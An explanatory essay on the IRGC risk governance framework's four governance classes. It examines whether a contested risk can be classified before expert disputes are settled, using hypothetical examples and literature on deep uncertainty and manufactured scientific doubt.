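# Whether a contested risk can be assigned a governance class before the dispute is settled

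## What are the governance classes, and what depends on them?

Risk governance is the actors, rules and procedures through which a society gathers information about dangers and decides what to do about them. It involves companies, scientists, campaign groups and the people exposed to a danger, as well as government. The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), an independent non-profit that advises policy makers, regulators and risk managers, published a general framework for it in 2005. A team of risk experts led by Ortwin Renn of the University of Stuttgart developed the framework, and its main text reappeared in a book as Renn (2008), *White Paper on Risk Governance*. IRGC (2017), *Introduction to the IRGC Risk Governance Framework*, is a shorter revision, though the IRGC still offers the 2005 text on its website as the "original".

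The framework has four phases. In pre-assessment, officials and interested groups define the problem and its boundaries. In appraisal, natural scientists estimate the physical harm while social scientists study what people fear or object to. In characterisation and evaluation, assessors and managers judge whether the risk is acceptable as it stands, tolerable if reduced, or intolerable. In management, the people responsible choose measures, carry them out and monitor the results. Communication, stakeholder involvement and attention to the social setting are part of all four phases.

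A risk receives one of four labels, called governance classes: simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous. Renn would have a mixed screening board assign the class. The procedures, participants and tools that come with a class are called its route.

### Why the IRGC sorts by knowledge

The more familiar way to sort risks is by size, meaning how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The IRGC framework includes a "traffic light" diagram for this, which plots probability against the extent of the consequences and marks zones of acceptable (green), tolerable (yellow) and intolerable (red) risk. The diagram only helps once somebody has numbers to put into it and there is some agreement on where the colours change. The governance class addresses the earlier questions of how good those numbers are and who should have a say in judging them.

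Renn ties complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity to the state and quality of knowledge about a hazard, rather than to the hazard's own properties. His reason is that some risk estimates cannot be checked. An estimate of next year's car accidents is easy to test because accidents are frequent and their causes are plain. If an event is rare or has tangled causes, one would in theory have to wait indefinitely to learn whether its estimated probability was right. Where nobody can check the number, assessors have to describe the knowledge behind it. Two dangers with the same expected death toll can therefore belong in different classes, if one figure is based on decades of statistics and the other on an untried model. A risk can also change class because people have learned more about it, even if the hazard has not changed.

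### The four classes

A risk is simple when its negative consequences are obvious, little uncertainty remains and nobody disputes the values at stake. Renn's leading example is car accidents, and IRGC cites compulsory seat belts as the kind of straightforward measure that suits simple risks. The term describes how hard a risk is to understand and judge, and Renn warns against equating simple risks with small or negligible ones. He puts regularly recurring natural disasters in the same class. Road traffic can kill thousands of people a year and still be a simple risk, because the statistics are good, the ways crashes kill are well understood and no party to the discussion thinks the deaths unimportant.

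A complex risk has many interacting causes that are hard to identify and quantify. A blackout across a large electricity grid is one example. The difficulty may come from causes that strengthen or weaken one another, from long delays between cause and effect, or from differences between the individuals exposed. Scientific work can usually make progress on these problems, so IRGC leaves complex issues largely to research and technical experts.

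A risk is uncertain when the data or models are too weak to support reliable estimates of its likelihood or harm. For example, city air may contain a pollutant at levels so low that no study can distinguish its health effect, if any, from chance. Renn divides uncertainty into five parts: variation among the people or things exposed, modelling errors, random effects, the limits of what a model includes, and ignorance. He thinks research can reduce the first two, while the other three can be partly described but not resolved. Placing ignorance in the second group is debatable, because research can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. This affects whether further study could move a risk out of the uncertain class.

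A risk is ambiguous when people legitimately differ about what the evidence means or which values apply. Bicycle helmets are a good example because the data on injuries are fairly clear, yet some countries let cyclists choose whether to wear one and others are more paternalistic.

Interpretative ambiguity is disagreement about what an accepted finding means, such as when experts agree that electromagnetic radiation intensifies brain activity but disagree about whether this is harmful or an ordinary bodily response. Normative ambiguity is disagreement about values, such as when everyone accepts the evidence on smoking but some governments restrict smoking heavily and others leave the choice to the individual.

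Both kinds start from a finding that the parties accept. Renn's glossary defines ambiguity as several legitimate interpretations of "accepted risk assessments results". Under this definition, a risk is not yet ambiguous just because two laboratories report different injury rates. IRGC's revised text is looser. It derives ambiguity from divergent perspectives on the risk, "including the likelihood and severity of potential adverse outcomes", so a dispute over the numbers themselves might qualify. The older definition is more useful because it separates ambiguity from uncertainty, and the two respond differently to research. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks*, a later restatement of the framework, points out that better data may reduce scientific uncertainty without lessening ambiguity at all. For example, more data on head injuries would not settle how much a parliament should value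 a cyclist's freedom.

IRGC expects most risks to combine several characteristics and lets the dominant one guide the choice of participants. The later restatement rates nuclear energy as highly complex and highly ambiguous but relatively free of uncertainty, and passive smoking as ambiguous with little complexity or uncertainty. *Governance Requirements for Complex Risks* gives the known health effects of smoking as an example of a simple risk, while Renn uses smoking to illustrate normative ambiguity. The two uses are compatible because the medical question is largely settled and the political one is open. A risk's class therefore depends on the question being asked about it. "How much does smoking shorten lives?" and "Should the state ban it?" may well get different labels.

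### What changes with the class

Renn pairs each class with a management strategy, a set of tools and a form of discussion. The table summarizes his scheme. The participants it lists come from his account of the four discussions.

| Governance class | Management strategy | Typical tools | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Routine: apply established rules and decision methods | Risk-benefit analysis, technical standards, economic incentives, labels, voluntary agreements | Agency staff, enforcement personnel and directly affected groups ("instrumental discourse") |
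| Complex | Establish the best available evidence; make whatever is exposed more robust | Delphi surveys, consensus conferences, meta-analysis, scenarios; safety factors, back-up safety devices | Experts from different scientific camps and anyone else with new knowledge to offer ("epistemological discourse") |
| Uncertain | Precaution; build resilience against surprises | Containment, best available control technology, persistence and ubiquity as stand-ins for risk estimates; several means to the same benefit | Policy makers, scientists and representatives of the main stakeholder groups ("reflective discourse") |
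| Ambiguous | Public discussion aimed at consensus or at least mutual tolerance | Conflict resolution, citizen panels and juries, consensus conferences | Directly and indirectly affected groups, including the wider public ("participative discourse") |

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the other experts' answers. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Renn uses "robustness" to mean protection against threats that people know in advance, and "resilience" to mean protection against unknown or highly uncertain ones.

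The class also affects who leads in judging whether a risk is tolerable. If complexity is high but little uncertainty or ambiguity remains, Renn would let the scientific assessors dominate that judgement. If large uncertainties remain and people draw very different conclusions from the results, he would have the risk managers lead.

### One chemical on four routes

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on a risk's governance class. A chemical coating keeps rain off jackets, but it washes out in the laundry, and traces of it reach rivers and then drinking water. In what follows, the substance and its uses stay the same, and only the class changes.

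If the regulator calls the risk simple, its staff treat the harmful dose as known and the required level of protection as already set by law. They meet the manufacturer, some of the exposed workers and the inspectors who will enforce the rule to work out which measure meets the legal goal at the lowest cost. This might be a limit on the amount per jacket or a washing instruction on the label. The jackets stay in the shops, and few people outside the meeting hear about the matter.

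If the risk is labelled "complex", the same regulator convenes toxicologists, water chemists and doctors, including some who disagree with one another. They have to find out whether detergents in the river strengthen the chemical's effect, how long any illness takes to appear and how much people differ in sensitivity. Members are chosen for the knowledge they can contribute, so an angler with twenty years of catch records might be included, but not one who merely dislikes the coating. Once the panel has its best estimate, the regulator can return to ordinary standard-setting with a safety factor added. Renn says this factor is normally 10 to 100 for exposure at work and 100 to 1,000 for the public. If animal tests showed no harm at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the public limit would be between 0.01 and 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, depending on the factor chosen.

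The consequences for the manufacturer are harsher if the regulator labels the risk uncertain. Officials then act without waiting for a reliable estimate of the risk. They look instead at properties that are comparatively easy to establish, such as how long the coating persists in water, how far it spreads and whether it can be removed. A persistent chemical already found in many rivers would do badly on all of them, even without a known case of illness. To keep every decision reversible, the regulator might allow the coating only on protective clothing for rescue workers, require a laundry that captures the waste water, and widen the permission step by step as monitoring results come in. Manufacturers, water companies, environmental groups, scientists and policy makers decide together how much ignorance they are willing to accept in exchange for the coating's benefits, and how much they would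 pay for an extra margin of safety.

Classifying the coating's risk as ambiguous opens the discussion to people who neither make the coating nor drink the water. A citizens' jury might hear evidence for several weekends and then consider a question no toxicologist was asked, such as whether hikers need this kind of jacket when older materials keep out most of the rain. Renn wants such deliberation to begin by asking whether the issue is about risk or about lifestyle and visions of the future. The jury could recommend against the coating even if the likely harm is slight, or accept a known harm because its members think the benefit is worth it and the burden is fairly shared.

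These routes are less rigid than they look in a table. Renn presents the scheme as general orientation and acknowledges the criticism that it links risk characteristics too tightly to particular forms of discussion. A case may also move from one route to another. If the expert panel on the coating acknowledges wide margins of uncertainty, Renn advises managers to use the precautionary tools. He also recommends regular reviews of simple risks, because they often prove less simple than they first appear. The starting label still matters a good deal, because it determines whether the jackets are on sale during the discussion and whether experts are the ones who conduct it.

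### First-order and second-order disputes

One kind of disagreement about the coating is a first-order dispute, which is about the hazard itself, such as how likely the harm is. For example, one toxicologist puts the chance that present levels of the chemical in drinking water damage the liver at 2 in 100, and another puts it at 20 in 100.

A second-order dispute is a disagreement about the state of knowledge: how good the evidence is, or whose view counts. Are ninety-day tests on rats long enough to detect slow damage? Should the regulator rely on studies that the manufacturer paid for and never published? Do the angler's catch records count as evidence? None of these questions asks directly what the chemical does to a liver. They concern how far anyone is entitled to an opinion on it. (Whether dry jackets are worth some harm to health is a dispute about values, and it belongs under normative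 ambiguity.)

A toxicologist who distrusts the rat tests will usually arrive at a different estimate from one who trusts them, but the two can also agree on the estimate while disagreeing about the tests. Suppose both give 2 in 100 as their best guess on the first-order question. One regards the studies as sound and would be surprised if the true figure lay outside a range of 1 to 3 in 100. The other thinks the tests were too short and the sample too small, and would not rule out anything from zero to 40. The first toxicologist would send the coating to the expert panel and then on to ordinary standard-setting, while the second would want it contained.

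## Does classifying a risk presuppose the answers that experts dispute?

The two toxicologists both put the risk from the jacket coating at 2 in 100, but they disagree about how good the studies are. The regulator has to settle that question before it can choose between an expert panel and containment, yet it was hoping that the right route would help to answer it.

### The argument in steps

The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

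1. The governance class of a risk determines its route.
2. The class depends on how much people know about the hazard and how far they agree on what that knowledge means.
3. In some contested cases, experts disagree about exactly these things.
4. Whoever assigns a class in such a case has to adopt some answer to the question in dispute.
5. The route therefore rests on an answer that the route was supposed to help find.

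The first step is largely true of the IRGC framework. Renn wants officials to classify risks at the beginning, then appraise, characterise, evaluate and manage each class differently. Because appraisal is one of these steps, the class affects how people examine the evidence as well as how they act on it. Renn calls the framework a "default option" and says users can and should deviate from it if necessary. But an official needs a reason to deviate, and the most likely reason is that the evidence is better or worse than the class implies.

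The second step restates Renn's view that the classes describe the state of knowledge. Even the complexity label depends partly on who assesses the hazard, although a hazard either has many interacting causes or doesn't. Renn says that assessors must judge how much complexity they can process. Forty chemicals in a river may be manageable for a laboratory with a good model of how they interact, but not for one without.

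The third step needs the most care, because experts can disagree about a hazard in ways that have no effect on its class.

### A circle and a regress

People easily confuse this circle with another puzzle. If experts disagree about the quality of the evidence, somebody has to decide whose view prevails. If people also disagree about who that should be, another person or body has to choose. For example, a regulator appoints a board, parliament sets the rules for appointing boards, and voters disagree about how parliament should set them.

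This is a regress rather than a circle, because each step raises a new question instead of returning to the same one. The remedy is to choose a place to stop, whereas breaking a circle would require information that doesn't depend on the disputed answer.

Some regresses stop by themselves. Suppose that toxicologists and local residents each list the people they want to judge the coating, and the two lists are identical. Then it no longer matters which group had the right to choose. In mathematics, a fixed point is a result that a procedure returns unchanged, and here both groups have arrived at the same one. But there can be more than one fixed point. If toxicologists would appoint only toxicologists and residents would appoint only residents, each board would endorse its own membership, and the outcome would depend on who made the first appointment.

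The regress arises for every collective decision, so it is not a special objection to risk classification. A town that wants a swimming pool could argue forever about who should choose the method for deciding where to put it. Towns still build swimming pools because somebody has the authority, under law or custom, to make the final decision.

Renn recognises that stakeholders may contest whether a risk is simple, complex, uncertain or ambiguous, and he gives the decision to the screening board, on which assessors and managers sit with industry, campaign groups and government agencies. This is a reasonable way to stop the regress, provided that people accept how its members were chosen, but it does much less about the circle. A mixed board may well judge better than a lone official would, since its members know different things, but it must still form a view on whether ninety days was long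 enough for the rat tests, which is the matter in dispute.

### Disputes that leave the class alone

A defender of the IRGC scheme could argue that classifying a risk is like sorting patients in a hospital. A nurse can send a man with chest pain to the heart clinic without knowing whether he is having a heart attack, because sorting takes less information than diagnosis. On this view, the board needs only a rough idea of what sort of problem it has, even if it doesn't know how dangerous the coating is.

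This defence succeeds when the dispute is purely first-order. The toxicologist who puts the chance of liver damage at 2 in 100 might admit that it could be anywhere from zero to 30 in 100, and the one who puts it at 20 in 100 might say anywhere from 1 to 50. Both think the data are thin, so they agree on everything the label "uncertain" requires, and the regulator can apply it without taking sides.

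The same holds if both think that the data are good but the causes are hard to separate. Renn says that complex risks often come with "major scientific dissent" about how harm varies with the dose, or about whether protective measures work. He would have the experts gather and test all the relevant claims, and he accepts that they may end up with a clearer picture of their disagreement instead of a single answer. So disagreement among scientists does not by itself show that the complex label is wrong or that assigning it presupposed an answer to their dispute.

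If doctors disagree about whether chest pain is a sign of anything, the nurse can no longer sort patients by that symptom without taking a side. A screening board faces the same problem in a second-order dispute about a hazard, because it sorts risks by the quality of the evidence, and the experts disagree about that quality.

Regulators often deal with such disputes by settling them in advance for all cases. Renn lists the conventions that have to be in place before an assessment begins, including what counts as harm, which tests are valid, and how to extrapolate from animals to humans and from high doses to low ones. These conventions can make a large difference to how uncertain a risk appears. Imagine that a tenth of the rats fall ill at a dose of 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while people receive 1 milligram per kilogram. Even if people react exactly as rats do, the human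 risk depends on the curve that joins the two doses:

- If harm rises in a straight line with the dose, 1 person in 10,000 will fall ill.
- If harm rises with the square of the dose, the figure is 1 in 10 million.
- If there is a safe threshold somewhere above 1 milligram, nobody will fall ill.

An agency whose rules prescribe the straight line gets one figure and may see little uncertainty, while a toxicologist who rejects that rule has three figures and no way to choose among them. Renn says that such conventions reflect expert consensus or come out of joint work by assessors and managers, and that relying on them does not discredit the results. That is fair while the consensus lasts. If it breaks down, the agency's confidence comes from its own rule, and assigning a class based on that confidence means siding with the agency against the toxicologist.

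### Three experts and an observer

The labels can be far apart. In an invented example, three experts estimate the chance that a new industrial process will cause a disaster in the next twenty years.

| Expert | Chance of disaster | Is the chance well known? | Preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05–0.2% | Yes | Ordinary standards with a safety margin |
| B | 80–95% | Yes | Abandon the process |
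| C | 0.1–90% | No | Containment, with small and reversible steps |

A and B disagree about the danger more sharply than the toxicologists did, yet A is about as sure as B. Their ranges are easier to compare in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The top of A's range is 4 times the bottom, and the top of B's is a little under 5 times the bottom. For C the factor is about 9,000. The highest odds that A allows and the lowest that B allows differ by a factor of roughly 2,000.

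If a screening board asks whether the risk is uncertain, experts A and B both say no. A thinks the chance of disaster is well known and very small, while B thinks it is well known and very large. An observer who has listened to all three experts and can't tell which of them is right says the risk is obviously uncertain, because their estimates run from 0.05% to 95%.

Renn writes of the knowledge "available" about a risk, and here the answer depends on whose knowledge that is. The board could treat the three experts as a group in several ways. It could ask them to vote on whether the chance of disaster is well known, and two of the three would say yes, even though no two experts accept the same figure. It could average the midpoints of their ranges, which gives about 46%, a number that both A and B consider impossible. It could use a single range that covers all the estimates and call the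 risk uncertain. Or it could follow the best-qualified expert, if it could identify that person. The choice of method affects the class and requires a judgement about how much credit each expert deserves.

The observer's label is attractive because it looks neutral. It is indeed neutral about the chance of disaster, since it favours neither A's low figure nor B's high one. But it is not neutral about the state of knowledge. A might say that B's model leaves out the safety valves and that anyone who checks the drawings will see this. If A is right, the observer's doubts reflect a lack of familiarity with safety valves, and the chance of disaster is well known to people who have looked into it. Someone who hears a seismologist and a fortune-teller make different forecasts has not learned that seismology is weak. To get from "I can't tell who is right" to "the risk is uncertain", the observer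 has to believe that neither A nor B is entitled to such confidence. That is C's opinion, and A and B both reject it. (Whether a dispute can be evidence for a label just by existing is a further question.)

The uncertain route also doesn't give A and B a compromise that both could accept. A would say that containing a process with a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster needlessly holds up a useful innovation. B would say that introducing it in small steps is reckless when it will probably end in disaster, and that the only sensible choice is to abandon it. Renn describes deliberation about uncertain risks as a search for balance between too much protection and too little, but A and B would each see the result as a serious error, in opposite directions.

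Renn suggests that when nobody can agree on the class, a worst-case analysis of the options for monitoring may be the only achievable compromise. The parties would ask whether they could detect harm in time and still remove its source. This may be wise, but close monitoring and reversibility are also the main tools for uncertain risks, so a board that adopts them whenever the class is in dispute has in practice sided with C.

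In some second-order disputes, every answer leads to the same decision. If society regarded any chance of disaster above 0.01% as intolerable, all three experts would have to recommend stopping, because even A's lowest figure is five times that limit. The disagreement would matter if the limit were 1%, because A's whole range is below it, B's is above it and C's extends from below it to above it. Renn similarly says that clearly acceptable and clearly intolerable risks are fairly easy to deal with, and that managers should concentrate on the ones in between.

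### Labels that move

Even when experts don't disagree, it can be hard to say which label fits a risk. The earlier smoking examples caused little trouble because smoking's effect on health and a ban on it are separate questions. Natural disasters are harder to classify. In a single text, Renn puts regularly recurring ones among the simple risks and lists "many natural disasters such as earthquakes" as examples of high uncertainty. His discussion of interpretative ambiguity also uses the losses an earthquake could cause to homes in Seattle to illustrate how experts might chart their differences.

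One could reply that he had different aspects of natural disasters in mind. Suppose a region has had 20 damaging earthquakes in the last 1,000 years. Someone drafting a building code needs the long-run rate, which is about 2% a year, and for that purpose the risk looks simple. A mayor who wants to know whether an earthquake will strike during next summer's festival can't find out, so to the mayor the risk looks uncertain.

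This explains the two labels but also reveals a weakness in the category of uncertain risks. Renn says the uncertainty about earthquakes is mainly "aleatory", meaning it comes from chance and would remain after any amount of research. But lottery results also depend on chance, and nobody proposes to contain lotteries, because the odds are known exactly. Precaution is therefore appropriate only when the odds themselves are in doubt. By that test, the region's earthquakes are a simple risk if a record of 20 events is enough to establish their rate, and an uncertain risk if it isn't. Two seismologists could disagree about whether the record is enough, which brings back the second-order dispute.

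Renn also puts genetic modification under two headings, giving the long-term effects of releasing genetically modified species into nature as an example of uncertainty and genetically modified food as an example of normative ambiguity. The reply that the headings cover different aspects of a risk works well here. Whether a modified plant will spread into wild meadows is an ecological question, while Renn reports surveys in which people's objections to the food had more to do with whether rich countries need it and whether anyone should tamper with nature. A government could sensibly send the two questions to different groups of people.

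The aspects are harder to separate for a pollutant that damages DNA, occurs in city air at very low concentrations and mixes with other pollutants. Going by Renn's examples, it could fit three labels. He illustrates complexity with toxic substances that strengthen one another, uncertainty with pollutants whose effects are too small to show up in the statistics, and interpretative ambiguity with low concentrations of substances that damage DNA. Here all three labels concern the same question of whether the air is making people ill.

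IRGC's advice to classify a risk by its dominant characteristic helps if one characteristic clearly outweighs the others, as value conflict does for bicycle helmets. For the pollutant, the board would have to compare six interacting chemicals, a health study that was too small, and a disagreement among doctors about what minor DNA damage means. These have no common unit. An epidemiologist who thinks the health data are worthless will probably say that uncertainty dominates, while a toxicologist who believes laboratory work has revealed how the chemicals interact will say that complexity does. Ranking the characteristics therefore requires the same judgement about the evidence as choosing a single label would.

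Even when everyone agrees on a risk's class, they may not know who should judge it. Where people share the same values but the evidence allows several interpretations, Renn would leave the judgement on tolerability to experts. Yet his management scheme puts interpretative and normative ambiguity in one class and prescribes a broad public discussion. The two passages are consistent if the public discussion is only for cases in which values are also in dispute, and his wording allows for this. But a board that has called the pollutant "ambiguous" must then decide whether the ambiguity is interpretative or normative before it knows whether to invite doctors or citizens.

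### Would better definitions help?

Loose terms seem to cause some of this trouble, but a tighter definition may still depend on the answers that experts dispute. Under a common definition, we face risk when we have probabilities and uncertainty when we don't. The online essay *Risk and uncertainty* quotes this view from Dominic Roser, who argues against it, and says that people rarely specify the distinction well enough. In the case of the three experts, A and B both have probabilities, so neither faces uncertainty under this definition, and C could leave the uncertain class at any time by picking a number. To prevent this, the definition would have to require well-founded probabilities, but the experts were arguing about whether A's and B's numbers are well founded.

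A more thorough attempt is Johansen and Rausand's 2014 engineering conference paper, *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*. They argue that the IRGC's two kinds of ambiguity, interpretative and normative, are vague and so closely related that the boundary between them is unclear. They also object that treating ambiguity as a special condition implies that other risks have a single objective description, which they think no risk has. Their main objection is that the IRGC limits ambiguity to conflicting interpretations of assessment results, and so can't explain how ambiguity enters an assessment.

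Johansen and Rausand's definition covers multiple interpretations of the "basis, content, and implications" of information about a risk. The basis includes the data and judgements behind an estimate, so a dispute over the length of the rat tests would count. The industrial process would therefore be ambiguous, since experts A and B start from conflicting premises. Under Renn's stricter definition it is not yet ambiguous, because there is no accepted result for them to interpret. If the board kept the IRGC's routes and replaced only the definition, it would have to invite the wider public to a discussion that might be about safety valves. Johansen and Rausand do not use the term this way. They regard ambiguity as a difficulty that can accompany complexity and uncertainty and make both worse.

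Johansen and Rausand also distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Linguistic ambiguity arises when a statement can have more than one meaning. A mayor and the building code's author may seem to disagree about whether earthquakes are uncertain, but the mayor means the date of the next one and the code's author means the rate at which they occur. Their disagreement ends once they notice this. Contextual ambiguity arises when people frame a problem differently or start from different premises, and so produce different but legitimate descriptions of the risk. Johansen and Rausand think standard definitions can reduce linguistic ambiguity, though poor or conflicting standards may increase it. They don't think people should necessarily try to reduce contextual ambiguity, because several perspectives can improve a decision.

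A and B could agree on exactly what "uncertain" means and still disagree about whether the process fits that definition. Better definitions would therefore solve the problem in the earthquake example but not the disagreement among the three experts.

Sorting risks by ambiguity at the outset is also difficult because, as Johansen and Rausand point out, conflicting interpretations may go unnoticed until an assessment is finished. Stakeholders may then reject the analysis and oppose the decision. A board could therefore follow the definition perfectly and still miss an ambiguity that was there from the start.

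Renn, the IRGC framework's lead author, has also returned to its categories. In *Some foundational issues related to risk governance and different types of risks*, Aven and Renn (2020) examined how people should interpret the four classes and proposed a modified system. Fifteen years after the IRGC first published its scheme, they thought the question of how best to characterise risks still needed clarification. Their work supports the view that the original terms were part of the problem. But no revision can remove the circularity if people still have to judge the strength of the evidence to apply it. Experts who disagree about that strength will disagree about whether the new description fits, just as they did about the old one.

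One could test a revised system by giving several boards the same files and counting how often their labels match. With four labels in equal use, boards that guessed would agree about a quarter of the time. A useful system would have to do much better than that on contested hazards, since almost any system will produce agreement about car accidents. Even then, boards might agree only because their members had all learned the same conventions. In the rat example, every board that used the straight line would report the same risk and the same small uncertainty, and they could all be wrong.

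A definition can avoid this circularity if it relies on facts that both sides accept. Renn's list of possible screening criteria includes persistence and ubiquity, meaning how long a hazard lasts and how widely it spreads. Two chemists may be able to measure both for the jacket coating while disagreeing completely about how it affects the liver. A government could go further and adopt a rule such as "treat any process with less than thirty years of operating records as uncertain". A, B and C can all confirm that the new industrial process has no operating records and agree that the rule classes it as uncertain.

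A would probably object that the rule treats all new processes alike, even those that engineers understand well. A bridge built to a familiar design from familiar steel also has no operating record on the day it opens. This is a good objection, and it shows that the disagreement is now about the rule rather than the process. That change may still be worthwhile, because a government can debate a general rule before anyone knows which companies or campaigners it will favour, and a board can then apply it without deciding whether A or B is right. However, the class no longer measures knowledge directly. Thirty years of records are only a substitute for understanding, and a fishery may have a century of records and still collapse for reasons that nobody foresaw.

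## Does the dispute itself show that the risk is ambiguous?

A thirty-year rule avoids the circle because anybody can count years of records. The parties to a dispute also know that they disagree, and this fact is more closely connected to the governance classes. If a risk is ambiguous whenever views on it persistently diverge, a screening board can identify the class by observing that the disagreement persists, without deciding who is right.

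Experts A, B and C could all agree, without changing any estimates, that their views on the industrial process diverge. The method works even when people dispute the label itself. Suppose a manufacturer insists that the jacket coating is a simple risk and an environmental group insists that it is ambiguous. Their dispute is further evidence that views diverge, so it supports the group's label. The manufacturer can hardly deny that the group disagrees, even if it finds the group's view unreasonable.

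The framework's own literature gives this reading some support. Renn traces ambiguity to "divergent or contested perspectives" on the severity or wider meaning of a threat. Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, go further, saying that quite a few simple and almost certain risks "can cause controversy and thus ambiguity". One of their examples of ambiguity is pesticide residues in food. Most analysts agree that the danger to health is extremely low, yet many people demand strict regulation.

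### Not knowing and not agreeing

In long-term planning, the term "deep uncertainty" covers both ignorance and disagreement. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses it for cases where "analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on" the model that relates causes to effects, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes.

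The word "or" means that disagreement alone is enough for deep uncertainty. A and B each claim to know the chance of disaster well, but they can't agree on it, so anyone who has to make a decision with both of them faces deep uncertainty. The term describes the group's situation, so A can accept it without becoming any less sure. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* has a shorter definition that leaves out values but also treats not knowing and not agreeing as alternatives.

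Lempert and colleagues can group the two together because they recommend the same method for both. Analysts generate hundreds to millions of possible futures by computer and look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of them, judged by the values of all the parties. A's model and B's model would each supply some of the futures, so the analysis can start before the dispute is settled. The IRGC's screening board has a harder task because it has to pick one of four routes.

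### Who decides which views are legitimate?

Renn's glossary definition of ambiguity counts only *legitimate* interpretations. A man who believes the coating is harmless because of his horoscope disagrees with the toxicologists, but his disagreement does not make the risk ambiguous. The board therefore has to decide which of the views it hears are legitimate before it counts them as evidence of ambiguity.

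Renn thinks all groups in society have the same right to raise concerns about a risk. But he would leave it mainly to people with relevant knowledge or experience to judge how far an activity threatens what those groups care about, and he thinks it wrong to give intuitive guesses equal standing with systematic observation. This is a reason to discount the horoscope, but it doesn't help with A and B, because both rely on engineering models.

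The framework's order of work creates another difficulty. A board that follows the definition would need to know the range of legitimate interpretations at the start, when it assigns classes. But Renn lists that range among the things that experts should work out during characterisation, which comes much later.

Whether an interpretation is legitimate is easier to judge than whether it is true. A judge can let a case go to trial without knowing who will win, and a toxicologist can call a colleague's reading of the rat tests mistaken but reasonable. If both toxicologists say this about each other, the board can record two legitimate interpretations without taking sides. But A wouldn't call B's model reasonable, because A considers leaving out the safety valves simply an error. A board that calls the model a legitimate interpretation has therefore rejected A's main point.

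The board could drop the word "legitimate" and count every view. Klinke and Renn put the word in brackets in their definition, and the IRGC's looser wording about divergent perspectives might allow this. But the board would then also count views that somebody has paid for.

### Manufactured doubt

The tobacco industry funded studies that questioned the link between smoking and lung cancer. Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt*, give this as a possible case of what the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described as manufacturing doubt, which means casting doubt on a scientific conclusion to delay political action.

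The known health effects of smoking are one of the framework's examples of a simple risk. If dissent were enough to make a risk ambiguous, cigarette companies could have changed smoking's class by funding a few studies. A long public discussion would then have replaced inspections and legal limits, with cigarettes on sale in the meantime. This could have backfired, because a regulator who took the same studies as a sign of uncertainty might have turned to containment. Campaigners who want to stop a harmless product have a similar incentive to keep a dispute going.

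A dispute is evidence that a risk is not simple only if experts argue about simple risks less often than about others. Suppose that 70 of every 100 risks that reach a board are simple, and that experts argue about 10% of the simple ones and 90% of the rest. They will then argue about 7 simple risks and 27 others, so a disputed risk has a 21% chance of being simple. Now suppose that companies pay for dissent whenever regulation would be expensive, and that experts argue about 90% of the simple risks too. They will then argue about 63 simple risks and 27 others, so a disputed risk has a 70% chance of being simple, the same as before the board heard any argument.

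One remedy would be to look at the dissenters' motives. Biddle and Leuschner test this idea on the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that, by their account, offered $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that reviews climate research. They think something is wrong with the offer, but find it surprisingly hard to say what. Wanting a particular result can't be the problem, because scientists often set out to obtain one. Wanting money or fame needn't be a problem either, since it can usefully lead researchers to pursue different lines of work. Research done *solely* for political or economic reasons is more worrying, but that is very difficult to prove, and some climate sceptics are sincere.

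Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. Siegel had testified for smoking bans in more than 50 cities, but in *Is the tobacco control movement misrepresenting the acute cardiovascular health effects*, he says that people accused him of taking tobacco money after he criticised anti-smoking groups for making inaccurate scientific claims. He also says that the managers of an email discussion list on tobacco policy expelled him. This is only his account, but a board that screened dissenters by reputation might have rejected his objection without looking at the science.

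Biddle and Leuschner propose a test that doesn't depend on motive. They distinguish "producer risks", which are the costs to industry if scientists wrongly accept that something is harmful, from "public risks", which are the costs to everyone else if scientists wrongly reject it. Dissent from a hypothesis harms the growth of knowledge, they argue, if four conditions hold together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences outside science.
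2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The dissenters avoid producer risks at the expense of public risks.
4. Producers and the public are largely different people.

Research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, shows how the test might work. Biddle and Leuschner report that 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harmful effects, while no industry-funded study did. If an honest study had a 90% chance of finding the link, the chance that five independent honest studies would all miss it would be 1 in 100,000. Some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to oestrogen, the hormone that bisphenol A resembles. Using this strain made a false alarm less likely but greatly increased the chance of missing a real effect. It also went against the written standard of an expert group convened by the US National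 Toxicology Program, which called for animals that respond to the type of substance under test.

Biddle and Leuschner also describe how bad dissent could mislead even a board that recognized it as bad. Politicians used flawed criticism of a well-known graph of past temperatures to make heavy demands on the climate scientists who had produced it. Answering these demands took time away from research, and other scientists may have learned to be cautious. Biddle and Leuschner quote Oreskes and Conway's report that some participants in IPCC discussions hesitated to make strong claims because they feared attacks. If scientists do hold back like this, a board that ignored the critics and listened only to mainstream scientists would still hear more doubt than those scientists felt. Biddle and Leuschner say the size of this effect needs more research.

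Other philosophers doubt that anyone can write a good test for harmful dissent. In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), Intemann and de Melo-Martín examined two popular criteria: that dissenters must respond to criticism and that they must share some standards with the people they criticise. They concluded that both fail. In *The Fight Against Doubt*, they later extended this criticism to the commonly proposed criteria in general and warned that the usual measures against bad dissent could make matters worse. Their alternative, summarised in *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust*, is to build justified trust between scientists and the public so that bad dissent does less damage. That may be good advice for a society, but it is little help to a board that has to assign a class this month.

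In a 2021 reply to them in *Philosophy of Science*, Boaz Miller defended a test with three conditions. Dissent is inappropriate if the process that produced it is politically illegitimate, if it distributes the risks of error unjustly, and if it requires an amount of evidence outside the accepted range. He also advises policy makers to ask what best explains a consensus or a dissent. For bisphenol A, the choice of rats explains the difference in results between the two sets of studies better than chance does.

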